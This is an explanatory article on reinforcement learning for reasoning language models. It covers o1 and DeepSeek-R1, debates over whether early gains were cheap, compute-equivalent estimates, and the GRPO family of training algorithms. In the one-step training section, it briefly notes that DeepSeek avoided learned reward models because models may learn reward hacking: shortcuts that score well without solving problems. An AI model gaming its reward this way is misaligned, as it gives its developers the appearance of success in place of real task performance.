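# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models: were the gains since 2024 easy early returns, and how long do they last?

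## Reasoning models, checkable rewards and the claim of easy early gains

Reasoning models are large language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The best-known early examples are o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Each company further trained an ordinary language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards successful attempts. The method suits problems in mathematics, science and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and scores in those subjects rose quickly once laboratories adopted it.

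One common explanation for the speed of these gains is that the method was new and laboratories had spent very little on it, so the first ideas and the first spending produced large improvements. If that is right, the pace since 2024 may be a poor guide to later years, and a forecaster needs to know when the easy gains will end.

### From base model to reasoning model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. DeepSeek built R1 from a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

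Post-training covers all the training that comes afterwards. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook by Verma (2026), divides it into three types. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning, the method behind most chat assistants, rewards answers that people tend to prefer, usually with a second model in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an ordinary program checks the answer, for instance by running a software test or comparing the answer with a known one. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented post-training recipe that kept the usual preference-tuning objective but replaced the second model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* notes that earlier researchers had done this for mathematics alone.

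A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes between a question and its answer. Each token in it takes computation, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), and using the model takes about two. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token, so its pre-training comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a single answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁴. Inference compute, the computation used to run a model, grows with the length of the chain of thought. By the same rule, 10,000 tokens require twenty times as much as 500.

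Before reasoning training, extra inference compute helped relatively little. According to the research institute Epoch AI, models such as the original GPT-4 improved when users asked them to work step by step, but with sharply diminishing returns as the chains of reasoning grew longer. Another approach was to sample many answers and take the most common one. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown notes that this raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, but that the benefit flattens out before 100 samples. Reinforcement learning changed this by training models to make use of a long chain of reasoning.

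### One step of training

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, shows the procedure in its simplest form. Each training step begins with 32 questions. The model generates 16 complete attempts, called rollouts, at each question, for a total of 512. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token with some randomness.

A program then scores the rollouts. For a mathematics problem, it takes the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box, and gives 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. R1-Zero also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning inside the designated tags, but the reasoning itself was not graded. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to score answers because, in long training runs, a model may learn shortcuts that score well without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking.

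The last part of the step is the update. For each question the training program works out how far every rollout stands above or below its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. If the reward depends only on correctness, its average is 0.25 and its standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It then draws new questions and repeats the cycle for thousands of steps.

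If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the correctness score gives the model nothing to learn from. Useful questions are those the model solves some of the time, so the method depends on what the base model can already do and on a supply of problems at the right level of difficulty.

DeepSeek's supply of reasoning problems was small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. It consisted of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily determine whether a proof was correct.

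### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 on 12 September, was the first public evidence that the approach worked on a large scale. Its main example was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem contest for strong high-school students. On the 2024 papers, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model at the time, solved 12% according to the announcement's text, or 9.3% in a single attempt according to its results table.

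Two charts accompanying the scores plot o1's AIME accuracy against compute, one for reinforcement learning and the other for inference, the time the model spends on each problem. Accuracy climbs steadily on both, in what the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes as a more or less straight line, and it rises at least as much with inference compute as with training compute.

The compute axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. If going from $100,000 to $1 million of training adds ten points, the next ten cost a further $9 million and the ten after that $90 million. The early gains from a new method on such a curve will always look large for the money spent. OpenAI put no FLOP figures on the charts and did not publish its algorithm, so outsiders could not tell how far along the curve o1 already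 was.

DeepSeek published a working method four months later. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the first version of the paper, or to 77.9%, according to the revised version. During training, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches without being programmed to. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites a researcher who calls the model "quite influential" in the work that followed in 2025.

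"Without worked examples" describes only the reinforcement learning stage. The pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and the DeepSeek team acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to the team, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then identifies and strengthens the good ones.

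R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, many of them cleaned-up output from R1-Zero, and the result scored 59.0% on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%. The team then fine-tuned on selected outputs and general material, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and ran a final round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. The 59.0% score after the first stage suggests that a good style of reasoning is fairly easy to copy once one model has developed it.

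### Amodei's claim

The best-known statement that these were early, easy gains came within days of R1's release, in Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that because this kind of reinforcement learning was new, "we are still very early on the scaling curve". All companies were spending little on it, and "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He expected them to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. For now, he wrote, the field was at a "crossover point", where several companies could produce a good reasoning model if they started from a strong pre-trained one.

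Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and his essay argues for strict American controls on the export of AI chips to China. R1 seemed to weaken the case for that policy, because if a Chinese company could match o1 cheaply, chips might matter less than the policy's supporters thought. The crossover point answers this objection by explaining R1's low cost as a temporary result of the method being new. The claim was therefore convenient for him, and he offered no training curve from Anthropic to support it.

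It does fit what others reported. OpenAI's charts have the shape he describes, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost only about $1 million. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote in a review at the end of 2025, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that RLVR had given a lot of capability per dollar. He wrote that most of the year's progress came from laboratories "chewing through the overhang of this new stage", meaning gains already within reach that nobody had yet paid for.

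### Three meanings of "low-hanging fruit"

People who call the gains "low-hanging fruit" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

One claim is that the first ideas were easy to find. The ingredients were simple and mostly public, but that doesn't mean the successful approach was easy to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the forerunners, which all date from 2021 to 2023: prompting models to reason in steps, sampling several chains and taking the majority answer, fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions, and training a verifier to pick the best of many candidates. The forum post *o1 a technical primer* calls o1's approach the simplest possible way to add search to a language model. Yet researchers had suspected for years that reinforcement learning would help language models to reason, and Epoch AI recalls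 that more elaborate attempts, such as the tree search that had worked for the board game Go, brought only modest success.

Amodei made a different claim, that the first spending was small. This claim is about money and compute, not how hard the ideas were to find. It describes catch-up scaling, the fast growth of an input that had been far below its useful level. An input that takes up 1% of a training budget can grow tenfold while the whole budget grows by 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget five and a half times as large.

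The boldest claim, that returns will soon fall, does not follow from low early spending. On a logarithmic curve, the return per dollar falls from the first dollar, but progress can still look steady for years if budgets keep multiplying. How long the gains last depends on how many more tenfold increases in spending companies can afford, whether the curve bends before then, and whether new methods arrive in the meantime. Amodei gave no date for any of this, and the only thing he expected to end "rapidly" was the period in which several companies could keep up. Brown, whose employer also has a stake in the answer, argues that inference compute can still be pushed much further: o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and by 2026 systems built around such models ran for days or weeks.

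### Why forecasters care

Economists who study research use the term "fishing-out" for the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. This differs from the falling return to compute, in which a laboratory gains less from each additional unit of compute spent on a fixed method. A better method lets the laboratory reach the same result with, say, half the compute, but fishing-out means that each further halving takes more research effort than the one before. A new method such as RLVR may open up a new supply of easy ideas for a while, but its early gains are little evidence of how hard further improvements will be to find ten years later.

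The distinction matters for forecasts about AI systems that do AI research. These forecasts often depend on the feedback parameter r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, fully automated research would speed itself up even on fixed hardware. If much of the progress since 2024 came from catch-up scaling, an analyst who credits all of it to research will overestimate how productive research was and will tend to set r too high. If the progress came from new ideas, the analyst still has to ask how quickly such ideas run out.

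In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It cautioned that work whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. A forecast for AI research as a whole has to cover that work too.

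## How large the first jump was

A rise from 12% to 74% on AIME is hard to compare with earlier advances, because a percentage point means something different on every test. Researchers often convert improvements into pre-training compute, since they know fairly well how extra pre-training raises scores. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

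### From a score to a compute multiple

The cleanest way to find this factor is by experiment. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without several innovations and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. A gain of 2x means the improved model reaches that error with half the compute. Nobody outside OpenAI could run such a test on o1, so in August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI inferred its gain from benchmark scores.

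They took one family of models, OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the models' scores and pre-training compute. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o. From the curve they read off how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match the reasoning model's score, and divided:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed to match the reasoning model / compute of its non-reasoning counterpart

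Suppose the ordinary model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the curve reaches the reasoning model's score at 1.8 × 10²⁶. The gain is then 9x, roughly what Ho and Berg found for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

They repeated the exercise on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and on a mock version of AIME. They also applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can think at length before answering. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, centred near 10x, and depended heavily on the test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks in a wider comparison showed no gain.

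Ho and Berg believe that the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. If so, that small addition produced as large a gain on these tests as a tenfold increase in pre-training. This supports Amodei's description of large gains for little money, though the comparison leaves out the cost of running the models.

### Training or longer thinking

Reasoning models score higher partly because training has changed them and partly because they write much more before they answer. These two effects can be roughly separated in Claude 3.7, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Ho and Berg counted the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off as the effect of training. They then divided the gain with thinking on by that figure to get the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were about equal. Since they multiply, an even split of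 a tenfold gain is about 3.2x each.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, read the same data differently in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted scores against the number of output tokens, on a logarithmic scale. The points for Claude 3.7 at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line, and Claude 3.5, with its much shorter answers, lies a little below it. Ord attributes the gap between Claude 3.5 and the line to training, because it compares the two models at the same number of tokens. He attributes the rise along the line, as answers become up to 30 times as long, to inference compute.

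| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The mock AIME figure is probably too high, because scores cannot fall below zero and a straight line fits poorly near that limit. Ord reports that the training part is still the smaller one with every S-shaped curve he fits instead.

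Most of the disagreement comes from how the two analyses treat Claude 3.7 with thinking switched off, which still writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5. Ho and Berg mention the extra tokens as a caveat but count their effect as training, while Ord counts it as inference. On MATH Level 5, Ord's line rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. Two to three times as many tokens should therefore add 6 to 9 points. Together with the 6-point gain at equal length, that puts the no-thinking model 12 to 15 points above Claude 3.5. Counting all of this as training raises training's share of the whole gain from Ord's 18% to between 35% and 44%, close to Epoch AI's half. Some of the remaining difference comes from the units, because Ord divides percentage points and Ho and Berg divide compute multiples.

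The chart has only one point for Claude 3.5, so it doesn't show what that model would have scored with thirty times as many tokens. Earlier models gained little from very long chains of thought. If Claude 3.5 was like them, nearly all of the 34 points depended on training, including the 28 that Ord assigns to inference. He accepts that training taught the model to use long chains productively. His percentages measure how much of the improvement costs extra each time someone uses the model, and they are the better guide for that purpose. Ord's later paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train as their base models, but about 30 times as much to run for most of the headline scores.

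That running cost may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the gains come largely with longer chains of thought, but reports that later models need fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold. By Ord's method, a model that reaches the same score with far fewer tokens has improved at equal length, so the shares he found for Claude 3.7 need not hold for its successors.

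Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that models may also use more tokens because they take on larger tasks, just as a person would need more hours for them. He suspects this explains most of the growth in 2025. It does little to explain the first jump, because both Claude models answered the same questions, so the extra tokens were extra effort on each one.

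### When running costs count

A compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it leaves out the extra compute a reasoning model uses to think longer when it answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison that includes this extra compute. A large model answered the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The team then fine-tuned smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

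Reasoning models usually scored higher than ordinary models of the same size. On open-ended mathematics questions, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters even scored slightly higher than an ordinary model with 14 billion (55.4% against 53.6%). When compute was equal, however, ordinary models usually did better. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion while using a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

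These student models were trained to imitate a teacher's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so the result does not apply directly to o1. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to pre-train the students, which favours the larger ordinary models. Boizard and colleagues nevertheless found that the gap in training efficiency narrowed as the models grew, and frontier models are far larger than any they tested.

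The value of extra thinking also depends on the task and on how much thinking the model already does. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark study, compares the same models at successive thinking settings. Going from low to medium raised the models' estimated ability by 0.37 in quantitative reasoning and 0.31 in logical reasoning. Going from medium to high added 0.22 and 0.26 respectively, but only 0.12 to 0.13 in world knowledge and in spatial and intuitive tasks.

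### How far to trust the tenfold figure

It is uncertain which base model each reasoning model came from. Ho and Berg call GPT-4o only the "likely predecessor" of o1, and think that o3 may have come from the later GPT-4.1. For Claude they rely on Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* announcement (2025), which describes the model in standard mode as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Willison gives the cut-off for Claude 3.7's training data as October 2024, the month Anthropic released its supposed base model. Anthropic must therefore have done at least some training on newer text, and part of the measured gain may come from that. If so, Epoch AI's estimate would be too high, and Ord's conclusion would be stronger, because the effect of reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller than he found.

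Data are also scarce. Ho and Berg could not fit a usable curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models, had no compute estimates for Gemini, and found no clear reasoning model in the Llama family. Even for OpenAI's models, the compute figures are guesses. An Epoch AI table of scores and training compute lists GPT-4o's compute as "Not known" and gives GPT-4 a 90% range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about five.

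Ho and Berg's method may also understate how much extra compute would match a reasoning model. Newer GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, and the fitted curve attributes the gains from both to compute, which makes extra compute look more effective than it is. Ho and Berg acknowledge this risk. In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, each tenfold increase in compute goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5 across models from many companies. By that trend, Claude 3.7's gains of 24 and 34 points in Ord's figures each correspond to two tenfold increases, or 100x, the top of Ho and Berg's range. A straight line is crude, and the MATH trend is noisy, but a different and equally reasonable curve can evidently change the answer by a factor of ten.

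Contamination has the opposite effect. If the training data included test questions, newer models probably saw more of them, and their scores would overstate the gain.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have used the equivalent compute. By early 2025, models were already training on nearly all the text on the public internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). Ho and Berg concede that a very large compute-equivalent gain may describe a training run that could not be carried out, since there is too little text for one many orders of magnitude larger than those behind the largest models of the time. A tenfold increase is more plausible, because OpenAI did something like it with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. According to OpenAI's system card (2025), the model "scales pre-training further" from GPT-4o. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*,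 a newsletter article, assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. It predicts the effect of that increase from Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of each other and so differ mainly in compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted or better.

### Checks from 2026

No one appears to have fully updated the estimate. Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, still gives the 2025 figure of roughly 10x for early reasoning models. Ho adds that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a growth trend. Epoch AI's list of its own research, *AI software progress*, runs to September 2026 and contains no replacement.

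GPT-4.5 allows a rough check of Ho and Berg's range. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and in a 2026 edition GPT-4.5 scores 8.3 points above GPT-4o. The step from GPT-4o to o1 was 13.3 points, from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 it was 7.5, and from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 it was 6.6. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's pre-training compute, those three steps are equivalent to increases in pre-training compute of about 40x, 8x and 6x. The compute assumption is shaky, and the 90% intervals on single scores are up to nine points wide. The DeepSeek figure is probably too low, because V3 had already been trained on the output of an earlier R1 model. All three estimates still fall inside Ho and Berg's range, and two are close to its centre.

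Even an exact figure would apply only to models of about the same size. Ho's review in Epoch AI's newsletter cites experiments in which the advantage of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, over an older design, the LSTM, grew from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ho suspects that the benefit of reasoning training also grows with scale, and that it would have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. This casts doubt on Ho and Berg's judgment that the jump from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the one from the Transformer.

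A proper test would vary pre-training compute and reasoning training together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this on puzzles, with 10 model sizes and 11 pre-training budgets, followed by fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning and then reinforcement learning. For a given model size, more pre-training consistently led to better results after fine-tuning, so the starting model matters even when the later examples are the same. The largest pre-training budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300,000 of Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4.

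## The training algorithms, from PPO to GRPO and its variants

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had published a year earlier. GRPO is a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers developed in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. When other teams tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result in early 2025, many fell short, and within months they had published a series of fixes to GRPO. Those fixes help test the claim that the first ideas in this field were easy to find.

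### PPO and the cost of a value model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to every action it could take next. For a language model, the actions are tokens. The simplest training method, the policy gradient, raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected.

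Generating rollouts is slow, so laboratories would like to use each batch for several updates. With the simplest method this often changes the policy so much that performance breaks down, according to Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO limits the damage by keeping track of a probability ratio for every token:

ratio = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that generated the rollout

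The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it with each update. For each token, PPO maximizes this quantity:

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 and its ratio has reached 1.3. The two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the token's probability further would not change the minimum, so the token contributes nothing to the update. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.3. The token still contributes to the update, because its probability has gone up when it should have gone down.

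Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result is 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping, partly because of a very poor result on one task. With clipping, it was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 0.2 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3.

PPO computes advantages using a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished rollout. If the value model predicts 0.3 partway through a solution, and the final answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, the next tokens receive an advantage of up to 0.7.

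*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons to avoid this second network. The first is that it is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a value model to match a 32-billion-parameter policy would need roughly another 512 gigabytes. The second is that the value model is hard to train. The reward is normally given only at the last token, but the model has to predict it accurately at every earlier token, perhaps thousands of tokens before the answer.

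### GRPO

GRPO removes the value model and uses the average score of a group of rollouts as the expected outcome. It keeps PPO's ratio and its clipping:

objective = average over rollouts of [ (1 / length) × sum over tokens of PPO's clipped term ] − β × KL penalty

The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy, and β sets its weight.

Subtracting an average from the reward may look arbitrary, but it reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. In a policy gradient, any fixed number B subtracted from the reward contributes B times the following sum, where p is the probability of each possible next token:

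sum of p × gradient of log p = gradient of the sum of p = gradient of 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline B contributes zero to the gradient on average. PPO estimates B with a value model, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

When 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the advantages are +1.73 for correct rollouts and −0.58 for incorrect ones, the same as in the earlier example with 4 of 16. The model again learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, and such groups are common with hard questions. A model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of 8 but only 4% of groups of 64.

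Group size seems to matter less once the model can sometimes answer a question correctly. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the training dynamics in which larger groups reduce the random variation around the reward curve but don't change its average path. The paper's training runs, with three language models and two group sizes, roughly match this prediction.

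The first GRPO experiment, in *DeepSeekMath*, produced modest gains. DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on mathematics and trained it on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question and at most 1,024 tokens in each. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH. A year later, R1-Zero was trained with the same algorithm and gained far more on AIME. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that the algorithm was not the main cause of the larger gain. R1-Zero had a far larger base model and much longer rollouts, and a program scored its answers, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model.

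The 2024 experiment also did not test GRPO's clipping, because DeepSeek made only one update per batch of rollouts and every ratio was still 1. Later teams found most of GRPO's faults when they made 4 or 16 updates per batch and let rollouts run to 20,000 tokens.

### Bias from length and difficulty

GRPO divides by the length of the rollout and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that both divisions distort the update.

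If two wrong rollouts have the same advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, dividing by length gives each token in the longer one a tenth of the penalty given to each token in the shorter one. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may account for some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

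Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. When 4 of 8 rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division multiplies each advantage by 2. When 1 or 7 are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the multiplier is 3.

The repair, which Liu and colleagues named Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), deletes both divisions:

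advantage = reward − group average

The sum over tokens is then divided by a constant, such as the maximum length. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in all five popular open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5 family with and without the repair, and compared the results on five mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter, which saved computation, but left accuracy about the same. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems, after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. That score is weak evidence of the repair's effect, because the base model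 was specialized for mathematics and already solved 16.7% with the same prompt format.

Two other papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *DAPO*, changed the same part of the formula in the same month, March 2025. They divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally whichever rollout it belongs to. Both kept the division by the standard deviation.

### Entropy collapse and wasted groups

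In *DAPO*, a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that anyone can download. The team's first GRPO run on the same model reached 30%.

One problem was entropy collapse. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell quickly during the run. For some questions the rollouts became nearly identical, which left few differences to compare.

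The DAPO team blamed PPO's upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it drops out of the update. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is no limit at all. Common tokens can therefore become near certain, while unusual ones, which might start a new line of reasoning, gain very slowly. The team's remedy was to set separate limits:

clip(ratio, 1 − 0.2, 1 + 0.28)

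If a token's probability rose to the upper limit with every batch, it would take 13 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.1 under the old limit and 10 under the new one. The team kept the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds were another source of waste, and they became more common as the model improved. DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch has 512 questions with mixed results. This requires more generation per step, but the team argues that it need not slow training, because a few very long rollouts usually determine how long a step takes. In the team's test, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner.

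The original program penalized rollouts that hit the maximum length of 20,480 tokens, even if the reasoning had been sound up to that point. The team first left these rollouts out of the update, then added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit. It also dropped the KL penalty, since a reasoning model has to move far from its base model.

The team added its techniques one at a time and averaged each AIME score over 32 attempts:

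| Training recipe on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30 |
| + leave out truncated rollouts | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own recipe | 47 |

The two changes to the central formula, the clipping limit and the token weights, added only 3 of the 20 points. The rest came from choosing which rollouts to learn from and how to score the ones that ran too long. This split depends partly on the order in which the team added the techniques. For example, dynamic sampling might have added less if entropy had already collapsed.

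### Clipped tokens that stop contributing

The Chinese company MiniMax had a similar problem with clipping and solved it differently. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model, describes the effect on words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in a chain of thought. These words were rare in the base model's output, so their ratios rose sharply after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from later updates. Because MiniMax made 16 updates with each batch, a token could miss nearly all of them. MiniMax tried DAPO's higher clipping limit but found it less effective in this setting.

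MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight of a token without removing the token:

min(ratio, 1 + ε) × advantage × log probability of the token

CISPO treats the capped ratio as a constant weight when it computes the update. If a token in a correct rollout has a ratio of 3, PPO with ε at 0.2 ignores it, while CISPO with the same upper limit includes it with a weight of 1.2. Capping the weight makes the update slightly biased, which MiniMax acknowledges and accepts in order to keep every token.

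MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, using the DAPO team's mathematics questions. CISPO scored higher than both after the same number of steps and matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. CISPO also uses DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so the comparison with DAPO nearly isolates the effect of the change in clipping.

### Unstable ratios in mixture-of-experts models

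Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3, have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. This saves computation but can destabilize GRPO training. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that in a 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts used for a given rollout changed after each update. Because a token could then pass through different experts, its probability could change sharply, and the ratios of new to old probabilities varied so much that training did not converge properly.

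Zheng and colleagues argue that the ratio was unsound even without this problem. The ratio comes from importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. The method relies on many samples, but GRPO has only one token at each position, so the ratio adds noise instead of correcting the estimate. The noise accumulates over long responses and can make the model collapse, often permanently. When the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and adjusted the settings, the model did not recover.

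Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

s = (probability of the response under the current policy / probability under the old policy)^(1 / length)

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so random swings largely cancel out. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently by about 0.1, the logarithm of s varies by only 0.001 over a response of 10,000 tokens. GSPO's clipping limits are therefore only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in the GRPO run. When a response falls outside the limits, all of its tokens are excluded from the update. GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster, according to the team's curves.

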